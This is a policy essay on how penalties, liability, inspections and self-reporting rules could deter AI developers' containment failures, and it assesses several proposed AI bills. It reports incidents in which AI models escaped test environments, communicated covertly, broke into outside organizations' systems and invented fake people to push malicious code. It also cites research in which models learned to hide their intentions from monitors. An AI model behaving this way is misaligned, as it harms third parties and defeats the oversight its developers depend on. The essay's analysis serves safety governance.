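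The approval requirement was a private arrangement between the two companies, and no law backed it. Microsoft could learn how real users responded to the model before a planned launch to compete with Google. The board could not fine anyone, and nobody is publicly known to have faced consequences for bypassing it. In Becker's terms, the gain from deploying without approval (G) was considerable, and the probability of punishment times its severity (p × S) was close to zero.

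OpenAI made the opposite decision four years later, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the company did so because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, citing a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

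OpenAI didn't need any government's approval for the launch, so fear of defying a government can't explain its restraint. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, about ten minutes' revenue for the company in the earlier example. The European Union's maximum is 3% of turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, which is enough for a company's lawyers to take seriously. However, a model can do badly in alignment tests without breaching European law.

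Customers were probably a stronger influence. OpenAI had just begun selling agents that send email and spend money on their users' behalf, and a model that exceeds its instructions is poorly suited to that work. It would harm paying customers first, and Karpoff's research suggests that reputation deters misconduct best when the people harmed are the company's own customers.

OpenAI also had political reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Sanders and Casar had announced their bill in early September, a few weeks before the news about GPT-6.1. Companies sometimes do more than the law requires to prevent stricter laws, though Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, calls the evidence for this among polluters suggestive but not definitive. Some of OpenAI's staff and managers presumably also thought releasing the model would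 be wrong.

Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these reasons mattered. The decision also set OpenAI back only a month or two, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back the model would have been much harder if customers had liked it, its dangers had fallen on other people, and OpenAI had had no quick way to fix it while a rival was about to launch.

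## Containment breaches: punishing carelessness and accidents

Penalties can influence decisions made before an unintended breach, such as how to seal a test environment and what to do if something looks wrong. People had already made such decisions when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though nobody at the company decided that the models should do that. By contrast, its executives did decide to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra two months later.

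### The breaches of 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of the training environments gave the models no internet access and no way to contact one another, but some models got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't realize how much the models had been communicating. An alert had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the responders decided not to halt the evaluation. After the July 5 incident, OpenAI fixed part of the problem and resumed its cybersecurity tests. Within a week, the models had escaped again and reached Hugging Face's servers.

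OpenAI had deliberately made these tests riskier by reducing the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It also didn't run the software that monitors a model's written reasoning. It later estimated that the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they no longer worked.

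OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which applies criminology to the year's incidents, adds a fourth incident that the first search had missed.

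In all four cases, the model was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, was connected. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* reports that neither knew about the connection until the review. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August and also traced it to an outside tester's mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

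The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on when it ran 122 cybersecurity tests between July 25 and 28 with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of the tests, models took 19 actions that the institute had not authorized, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project, but the volunteer refused. Faulty instructions had left some models with no permitted way to finish the task, but Lemieux and Abouzeid note that others behaved the same way with correct instructions.

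On September 20, another OpenAI model reached the public internet during training. In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed this couldn't happen. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

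OpenAI's staff let a suspicious evaluation continue in June but stopped everything in September. No new law had taken effect in between, but OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed. It had also adopted a rule that responders must pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

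### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

A law that punishes breaches could require proof of recklessness or negligence, or it could impose *strict liability*, under which the company pays for any breach, however careful it was. Economists compare these rules by asking how much care each one makes people take. If x is the cost of precautions, p(x) the chance of a breach with those precautions, and H the harm a breach does, the best level of care minimizes

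x + p(x) × H

Suppose a breach would cause $100 million of harm and the law sets the fine at the same amount. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Precautions for one test | Cost of precautions | Chance of a breach | Precautions plus expected harm | Company's expected cost if it is fined for one breach in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setup | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $2 million |
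| Independent check that the environment is sealed | $0.5 million | 4% | $4.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Check plus live monitoring | $2 million | 1% | $3 million | $2.2 million |
| Check, monitoring and separate offline machines | $8 million | 0.5% | $8.5 million | $8.1 million |

The independent check plus live monitoring is best for society. A company that paid for every breach would choose it too, since it would bear the costs in the fourth column. If the government fines only one breach in five, the company does better with the independent check alone. The fine would have to exceed $250 million before monitoring became worthwhile for the company.

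Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken reasonable precautions owes nothing for a breach. If the court would require monitoring and breaches are always detected, the company again chooses monitoring, at a cost of $2 million instead of $4.5 million. However, the court has to know which precautions are reasonable. Under strict liability, the company decides which precautions to take, and it understands its own models better than the court does.

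Strict liability also affects how many tests a company runs. Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that under strict liability even a careful company pays for the accidents it can't prevent, so it will undertake a risky activity only if the benefit is worth that cost. This is usually an advantage, but the public gains a good deal from learning whether a model can hack, while the developer may gain little. A developer could avoid liability for test breaches by testing less, and then release a model whose abilities nobody had measured. A negligence rule is less of a deterrent to testing, provided the company can tell in advance what the court will expect.

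The usual practice in July 2026 was not very careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute ran hacking tests without the safeguards that customers get. Experts told Axios (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026) that the incidents came from preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Security researchers quoted in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) said companies that remove a model's guardrails could do more to seal the test environment.

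Following industry practice doesn't necessarily protect a company from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

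A test team has to do less to meet a recklessness standard than a negligence standard. It mainly has to stop when it knows something is seriously wrong. OpenAI's responders on June 27 had at least a warning, and they continued. But the staff who saw the problem in May weren't the leaders who handled it in July, and a prosecutor would need to find one person who knew enough. Large companies divide knowledge this way, as the Massey Energy case showed.

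The recklessness offense in ControlAI's draft concerns the risk of developing superintelligence, so letting a model out of a test environment wouldn't be a crime in itself. Under Section 8, the court considers how foreseeable the risk was and whether the defendant ignored warnings or test results. Failing to take a government-prescribed precaution can be enough to prove recklessness unless the defendant has evidence to the contrary.

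Section 8 also requires the court to take a defendant's extra precautions into account, unless they were meant to manage the risks of superintelligence rather than prevent its development. A sealed test environment is that kind of precaution, so a company that spent heavily on containment might get no credit for it at trial, though the judge could consider it at sentencing. If Parliament wants developers to contain their models well, it should remove this exception.

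Existing hacking laws don't easily fit these breaches. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says that the crime is knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

### Do inspections and lawsuits make people more careful?

The best evidence that enforcement reduces accidents comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4% drop in injuries and a 26% drop in the cost of injuries. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or business failures.

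The workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, so the result avoids the bias toward the worst offenders that made the corporate-crime averages in the previous section hard to interpret. Workplace injuries are also unintended, like most containment breaches. But a 9.4% reduction is fairly small. If inspections reduced breaches by the same proportion, a 10% chance of a breach would fall to about 9%.

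Inspections can deter carelessness with smaller fines because they catch missing safeguards more often than breaches reveal them. In the table, a company that stops at the independent check has a 4% chance of a breach, and the government punishes only a fifth of breaches, so the chance of a fine is 0.8% per test. If an inspector visited 30% of tests and fined companies $10 million for missing monitoring, the expected cost of going without it would rise by $3 million. Monitoring would then be the cheaper choice, with a fine far below $250 million. The government could also act before anyone was harmed.

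An inspector needs to know what to look for. Anyone who had tried to reach an outside website from Anthropic's test environment would probably have found that it was connected to the internet. OpenAI had tested its environment, but the models got out through unknown flaws. An inspector would probably have missed those flaws too, but could easily have asked why nobody was monitoring the models. OpenAI seems open to such rules, since its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

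Publicity can multiply the effect of an inspection. Matthew Johnson (2020) found that each press release the US workplace safety regulator issued about serious violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as about 210 extra inspections would have. Anthropic's search of its own test runs two days after OpenAI's disclosure is a small example of this effect among AI companies.

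Evidence from medicine gives much less reason to expect liability to make people careful. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies comparing places and periods in which American doctors faced a higher or lower risk of being sued for negligence. Of the 20 studies that looked at patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued, and five found limited evidence of one. In obstetrics, nine of 16 studies found no link between legal risk and outcomes such as birth injuries.

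Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied a rule that kept American soldiers from suing over their treatment in military hospitals. Doctors who couldn't be sued provided about 5% less inpatient care, measured by cost, with no detectable harm to patients. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to provide extra treatment that did little good. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that hospital safety gradually worsened after five states limited the damages patients could win.

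Malpractice law may deter carelessness only weakly because the penalty is so uncertain. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim, and many of those who did file had not been victims of negligence. Insurance also pays most awards. An AI company would pay a government fine itself, and it has detailed logs of what its models did. Liability might therefore deter AI companies more than it deters doctors, but only if someone outside the company finds out about the breach.

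### When punishment keeps breaches secret

Outsiders may never learn of a containment breach unless the developer discloses it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and that the two victims the company managed to reach had not noticed anything. Hugging Face, by contrast, had already announced that someone had attacked it when OpenAI came forward.

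Lemieux and Abouzeid think that nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside the duty to report under California's SB 53. Much of what is known about them therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. In September, OpenAI went further and published six reports under its voluntary *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A heavy penalty for every breach would give companies a reason to stop disclosing incidents voluntarily.

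Aviation regulators faced this problem decades ago. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It has received more than two million reports, and NASA removes names before sharing what it learns from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot found to have broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it.

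Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 its parliament protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported promptly, and made it an offense not to report them. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg (2003), who worked for the Danish air traffic service, wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Controllers are very unlikely to have made 65 times as many mistakes, so they must previously have left most of them unreported. But because the protection and the duty to report were introduced together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase. The increase also doesn't show that flying became safer.

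Punishment can also discourage a company from finding its own breaches. The law professor Jennifer Arlen explained why in 1994. If m is the amount of monitoring a company does, n(m) the number of violations it commits, q(m) the chance that the government learns of each one, and F the fine, the company's expected fines are

n(m) × q(m) × F

Monitoring reduces the number of breaches, but it also makes each breach more likely to be detected, because it creates logs and witnesses. If the chance of detection rises by a larger factor than the number of breaches falls, a company that monitors itself can expect to pay more in fines than one that doesn't.

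Suppose a developer that doesn't monitor its tests has 10 breaches a year, and the government discovers one in ten. If the fine is $10 million per breach, the developer expects to pay $10 million a year. Monitoring reduces the number of breaches to six, but the government now learns of half of them, so expected fines rise to $30 million. Multiplying the fine by ten gives the developer even more reason not to monitor, because monitoring then adds $200 million to its expected fines instead of $20 million.

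AI companies detect only part of what their models do. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its published cases. The company could expand that coverage, but under strict liability its lawyers might oppose doing so.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has a mild form of the same problem. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may never learn such facts and so never start the 72 hours, while looking creates a legal risk. If a court decided that OpenAI's 72 hours had begun in late May, a penalty of $1 million a day would have reached about $50 million by July 21, when the company disclosed the breach.

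The Act doesn't fine companies for the breach itself, which makes reporting much less frightening, and the reporting channel is confidential. But a developer must also follow its own published safety framework, and a report may show that it didn't. The section that requires reporting doesn't lower the penalty for developers who come forward.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

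Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) showed that a government can reward self-reporting without weakening deterrence. It sets the penalty for a reported violation slightly below what the company would expect to pay by staying silent. If R is the penalty after a report, the company reports when

R < q × F

In the example, a developer that doesn't monitor its tests faces a 10% chance of a $10 million fine for each breach, or an expected $1 million. The government can therefore fine companies about $1 million for each breach they report. The developer that monitors its tests then reports all six breaches and pays $6 million a year, while the one that doesn't still expects to pay $10 million. Monitoring saves $4 million a year in fines, and since the expected fine per breach is about the same with or without it, companies have as much reason to prevent breaches as before.

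Kaplow and Shavell emphasized that self-reporting saves the government the cost of investigating. For containment breaches, early warning probably matters more. A victim that learns of an intrusion can change its passwords and look for damage, and other developers can check whether they have made the same mistake.

One objection to leniency is that it lets careless companies off repeatedly. A developer with billions in revenue could accept paying $6 million a year and keep running sloppy tests. The government could raise the penalty for a second breach with the same cause, much as aviation regulators withhold protection from pilots with a recent violation. But if the penalty for a reported breach (R) rises above the expected fine for hiding it (q × F), the company has a reason to hide the second breach. For the developer that monitors itself, q × F is 50% of $10 million, so the government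 can raise the penalty for a reported repeat to almost $5 million. To go higher, it would have to fine concealment more heavily or get better at discovering it.

American environmental regulation provides some evidence on both points. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that companies were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Leniency seems to work only when companies think they might be caught. Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that reported violations and promised to police themselves later complied better and had fewer accidental toxic releases. Companies that volunteer may have been planning to improve anyway, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of them are abusing the reduced penalties.

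ControlAI's draft would limit leniency to companies that took the prescribed precautions. This answers the objection about careless companies, but it gives the most careless ones no reason to report their breaches, which may be the most dangerous. Offering them a smaller reduction in penalties would work better than offering none. The draft does offer reduced liability to people who help expose someone else's offense before they come under investigation themselves.

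The threat of prison makes individual employees more tempted to hide a breach. An engineer who has left a connection open can often close it before anyone else notices, and a company can't report a breach that its own staff have hidden. The Danish law suggests a reasonable compromise of protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes and punishing those who cover them up. People who hide a mistake do so deliberately and have time to think about the consequences, so a penalty for hiding it can deter in a way that a penalty for the original mistake can't.

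### Threatening the AI system itself

The models in these incidents sometimes recognized that they were breaking rules, which raises the question of whether a threat could deter the models themselves. "'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn" (2024), by the legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor, argues that it could. They consider cases where no human deserves punishment, such as a trading system that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They argue that a system built to maximize a reward will weigh a penalty against that reward, even if blaming the system makes no sense.

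Lemieux and Abouzeid found no evidence in the 2026 record that the models held back because they expected punishment. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalized models in training for expressing bad intentions in their written reasoning. The models learned to hide their intentions and kept misbehaving. If training is the only way to punish a model, penalties may teach it to evade detection unless developers avoid penalizing the signals they use for monitoring.

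Research on human offenders can't establish how models respond to penalties in training, and the pending bills don't depend on the answer. A model can't be imprisoned or fined. The developer decides how to train it, so Lemieux and Abouzeid treat every measure aimed at the model as the developer's duty.

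## How the proposed penalties measure up

Legislators can raise a maximum sentence without hiring more inspectors, so bills about frightening technologies tend to carry severe penalties. The extra years do little more to deter most offenders, and very severe penalties can also weaken a law.

### When the maximum is too high

The economist George Stigler revived Bentham's rule about graver and lesser offenses in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If a thief would lose a hand for taking $5, Stigler wrote, the thief might as well take $5,000. Call the lesser offense 1 and the graver one 2. Someone who is going to commit one of them anyway chooses the graver when

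G₂ − G₁ > p₂ × S₂ − p₁ × S₁

If keeping a forbidden model in-house and releasing it both carry 20 years, and offenders are equally likely to be caught, release adds nothing to the expected sentence, so any extra gain is enough to make it worthwhile to the offender. A single maximum weakens deterrence less when the graver act is easier to detect. With a 10% chance of punishment for keeping the model and 30% for releasing it, release adds four years to the expected sentence. Judges can also sentence below the maximum.

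California's three-strikes law offers a test of this. Radha Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, estimated that people with two strikes committed fewer crimes under the law, but that the crimes they did commit were 9 percentage points more likely to be violent. Some also moved their crimes to neighboring states. Iyengar had to compare offenders with different records, so her estimates are open to the kind of doubt Roodman raised about other research on the law.

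High stakes also make juries cautious. James Andreoni (1991) modeled this in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*. If convicting an innocent person seems k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a juror should convict only when the probability of guilt is above

k / (1 + k)

When k is 9, the juror needs to be 90% sure. If a longer sentence raises k to 19, the juror needs to be 95% sure, and some guilty defendants go free.

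Stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was once punishable by death in England, and juries often openly avoided that penalty by valuing the goods at 39 shillings. Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson (2018) studied London trials from 1715 to 1900 and found that juries became harsher after Parliament abolished the death penalty for an offense. In a modern case that fits the pattern, a jury acquitted Don Blankenship of the felonies and convicted him of the misdemeanor, though the jurors may simply have found the evidence for the felonies weak.

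If doubling a sentence from 10 years to 20 cut the chance of conviction from 60% to 40%, the expected punishment would fall by about 30% for someone with the average discount factor in the Italian pardon, 0.74. For a very patient engineer, with a factor of 0.99, it would rise by about a quarter.

Some harms are larger than any penalty. Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined defendants who can't pay for all the damage they might do. A company with assets A chooses its precautions to minimize

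x + p(x) × min(A, H)

where x is again the cost of precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident and H the harm. Take a developer worth $500 billion whose model might cause $10 trillion of damage. A $10 billion security program would cut the chance of that from 0.5% to 0.1%. It would save society an expected $40 billion, but it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $2 billion, so the company wouldn't buy it. Raising the fine changes nothing, because the company has no more to lose. If its managers also think there is only an even chance that courts would be working after such a disaster, the $2 billion shrinks to $1 billion.

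A government can avoid this problem by punishing the missing precaution before anything goes wrong. In the example, an expected fine of just over $8 billion for skipping the security program would be enough, and the company could pay it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also argue for acting early. They note that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and that waiting for an equivalent disaster with an AI system nobody can control may mean acting too late.

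### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The leading AI companies would be breaking this law on the day it took effect, going by its sponsors' own description of current models. That removes marginal deterrence for companies, because a developer already liable to dissolution for today's model has nothing further to lose by training a more dangerous one. Prosecutors would presumably give companies time to comply, but then the real penalty scale would depend on prosecutors' unwritten judgments. The 20-year maximum for individuals has the same flaw in a milder form, since a judge can give a shorter sentence to someone who kept a model with one forbidden trait than to someone who built superintelligence.

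Staff would hear about the law, but they might not know whether it applied to their work. Reason points out that the bill covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as well as the six listed traits. It also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Two juries could easily disagree about whether that "greatly" accelerates research.

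The new department would improve detection more than the prison term would. Sanders and Casar want it to monitor advanced systems at every stage of development and use, and to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. Violations of the pause would also be fairly easy to detect. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 290,000 days to reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, and even 10,000 such chips would take about a month. A company would struggle to hide a training run of that size from an inspector with access to data-center records, though better training methods may eventually produce dangerous models below the threshold.

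The sponsors' evidence is mostly about slow detection. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called it shocking that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its July breach. Monitoring might have caught the breach sooner, whereas a longer prison sentence would not have.

Neither the sponsors' summary nor their announcement mentions any protection for people who report violations. Without such protection, liability for recklessness could silence the engineers who know most. However, according to Cappelletti, current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. If Sherman is right about defiance, a law with supporters inside the companies should provoke less of it than one imposed entirely from outside.

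Lawsuits could delay enforcement. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a requirement to get approval before releasing a model. They expect much more trouble for any law that makes AI research itself secret. The bill's charter system resembles the approval rules they consider defensible, and because Congress would create it directly, it avoids disputes over whether an agency has exceeded its powers. They also warn that agencies write rules too slowly for AI, but under this bill slow rulemaking would prolong the pause.

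If the bill reduced dangerous conduct, the pause would probably be the main reason. Large companies with landlords, lenders and cloud contracts would mostly obey it, and a model that nobody trains can't leak or escape. That effect doesn't depend on whether the 15th year of a prison sentence deters an individual engineer.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act does much more to find violations. Under the U.S. House text, every large developer would need an annual outside audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organization and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The organization would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If the organization found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

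Companies would choose their own verifiers, which is a weakness. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally picked and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

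The Act uses part of that design. It bars companies from tying an annual auditor's pay to the results, and it lets the government order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. Assigning verifiers at random would be an easy improvement if there were enough to choose from.

The penalties rise in sensible steps. They are lowest for failing to register, higher for breaking the reporting and audit rules, and highest for defying an emergency order, the only violation that could also bring prison. A company that has already missed a reporting deadline therefore still has much to lose by ignoring an emergency order.

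Juries would also have an easier job, because an enforcement case can't reopen the validity of a final order. Jurors wouldn't have to decide whether the model was dangerous. The reluctance to convict that Andreoni describes is less of a problem when the main question is whether an executive knowingly defied an order.

The threat, however, depends on the secretary issuing the order. Under the Act, the secretary "may" do so but does not have to, even after a verifier has reported an imminent catastrophe. If the secretary acted in only one such case in five, the prison term would not apply in the other four.

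Some staff might not know that an order existed. The secretary must publish final orders, but the provisional order that comes first goes only to the developer and to committees of Congress. An engineer who had never heard of a provisional order couldn't willfully violate it. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to give a copy to everyone who works on the model.

The Act would do little to deter a leaker. An emergency order binds the developer and people who knowingly act with it, but an employee who posts a suspended model's weights online is acting against the developer, so the order might not bind that employee. It wouldn't bind strangers who downloaded the files either. The Act would at least require the developer to report the theft.

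Members of the public, presumably including employees, could report incidents to the government confidentially. But the Act has no section protecting employees from retaliation, and it would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. A court might have to decide whether the Act would override California's protection for AI employees. Congress could avoid the question by adding the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the bill.

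### The British bill

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the British bill as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. ControlAI's draft sets a maximum sentence of life in prison both for intentionally working on automated AI research and for building or deploying superintelligence. A researcher who has already committed the first, less serious offence would therefore risk no additional sentence by committing the second.

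The draft bill instructs judges to consider an offender's seniority, precautions and cooperation only for offenses under Part 2, and the offense of automating AI research is in Part 3. British judges would probably consider these factors anyway, but Parliament should correct the omission, because they distinguish a junior programmer from the head of the laboratory.

Compliance might be easier than the life sentence suggests. An AI system counts as doing research with "material autonomy" only if a person hasn't approved its aims and methods before each important stage. A company could therefore stay within the law by having someone approve each of these stages. The rule is useful if that person checks the plans carefully, but approving them without a careful check may also satisfy it.

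Concealing information carries only two years in prison. Suppose an executive would get 20 years if convicted, and destroying the training records would cut the chance of conviction from 60% to 30%. That would reduce the expected sentence by six years, so the executive would still be better off destroying the records even if certain to serve two years for it. Prosecutors in England could charge some cover-ups as perverting the course of justice, which has a maximum sentence of life in prison, but they would have to prove an intention to obstruct justice. Defying an emergency direction also carries two years, although it would be among the easiest offenses to prove. The FRONTIER Act allows up to ten years for much the same offense.

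The draft is strongest on detection. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report the suspicion. Inspectors could enter offices and test a model, and could bar the company from watching the tests or keeping a record of them, so that it couldn't train its next model to pass.

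The draft also calls for anonymous channels for whistleblowers and for making it a crime to retaliate against them. But the government would have six months to write these rules, while the offenses that carry life in prison would take effect after three, so engineers could face those sentences before any protected channel existed. And the draft requires immunity only for offenses under Part 4, such as obstructing an inspector. Read literally, it doesn't require immunity for the offenses that carry life.

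A company could also avoid the law by moving its work abroad. The offenses apply only when a substantial part of the work happens in the United Kingdom, or when someone directs work there. The two-strike offenders in Iyengar's study crossed state lines to avoid California's penalties, and an AI company with offices in several countries can move a research team much more easily.

### The transparency laws already in force

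California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act apply today, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January. None carries a prison sentence, and their penalties are mainly for companies that fail to publish, assess or report risks.

SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and by then the files may have been abroad for months. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. SB 53 is better at informing staff, since developers must tell covered employees about their right to report dangers, by posting a notice or sending one every year. Its fines are too small to change a launch decision, though a company that published a false safety statement would also have to explain itself to customers and investors.

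The European law has more force. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The paper-mill research suggests that companies will take these powers much more seriously after the Commission first uses them. EU whistleblower protection has also covered breaches of the Act since August 2026.

### The case for severe penalties

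A small fine can make misconduct more common. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups there roughly doubled and didn't fall when the fine ended. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A developer with billions in revenue may likewise treat the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10,000 a day as the price of not registering.

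A prison sentence is much harder than a fine to mistake for the price of breaking a rule. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses condemnation, while a parking ticket doesn't. If a long maximum sentence convinced engineers that releasing weights was shameful, it could influence even those who never calculate the odds. It would do so by changing the ethics and expectations that Cram and colleagues found were closely linked with following security rules. But people can condemn an act without a law against it. Mark and Scher note that physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld atomic research from publication early in the Second World War, before any government required secrecy.

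Long sentences also help prosecutors obtain guilty pleas and testimony. A defendant who faces a 60% chance of conviction and five years in prison if convicted should accept a plea bargain of up to three years. If the likely sentence is 15 years, the same defendant should accept up to nine, or testify against a superior in exchange for a much shorter sentence. In 2018, according to the Pew Research Center, 90% of federal defendants pleaded guilty and only 2% went to trial. Severity can therefore raise the certainty of punishment, which is the opposite of what Andreoni predicted. Long sentences can also frighten innocent people into pleading guilty.

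Prison keeps offenders away from AI systems, which matters if they might repeat the offense at another company. A court order banning them from working on frontier models would achieve most of this more cheaply, as long as they stayed in the country.

The best argument for severe penalties is that some acts are so destructive that even a tiny reduction in their likelihood is valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone releases a model that does $1 trillion of damage. If longer sentences reduced that chance by 2%, to 0.98%, they would save an expected $200 million a year, far more than it costs to keep a few people in prison.

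By the same arithmetic, if the longer sentence also made colleagues less willing to report suspicions, and this raised the risk by 3%, the law would lose $100 million a year. Nobody can measure either percentage, so it is safer to reserve very long sentences for deliberate acts such as selling weights, where the offender would not have confessed anyway and colleagues don't risk incriminating themselves by coming forward. Very long sentences for other offenses could discourage reports from employees who fear that their own ordinary work might be criminal.

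### Stopping people who don't fear punishment

Spending on prevention works on everyone, including a leaker who wants a trial, an agent who can flee the country and a tester who makes a mistake. Suppose that people whom penalties could deter account for 40% of the risk that a model's weights get out. A law that halved their attempts would reduce the total risk by 20%, and even perfect deterrence would leave 60% of it. Limits on copying that stopped half of all attempts, whatever the motive, would halve the risk. Together, the law and the copying limits would reduce it by 60%.

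Sanders and Casar's comparison with the penalties for developing nuclear weapons probably overstates how much prison deters. Mark and Scher note that there are no widely publicized reports of anyone but a state possessing a nuclear weapon, but building one takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and nobody can copy. The closest equivalent for AI is the large supply of chips needed for training. Running stolen weights takes far fewer chips than training does, so a government that controls only chips would leave the weights unprotected.

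Nuclear regulation's treatment of accidents is a better model. American reactor builders have needed permission to build and to operate, and have had to include features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest similar requirements for AI, such as keeping systems physically disconnected from outside networks and blocking the removal of weights.

Developers already have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but by Shavell's argument they will spend too little, because most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A fine for weak security, imposed after an inspection, threatens a company that can weigh the penalty and pay it. The improved security then helps protect the weights from individuals who don't weigh penalties or pay fines.

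Security measures do little to stop an executive who wants to launch a model, because the executive can usually order staff to remove them. Credible penalties therefore matter more than security for preventing unauthorized deployment. Security is also expensive and slows legitimate work.

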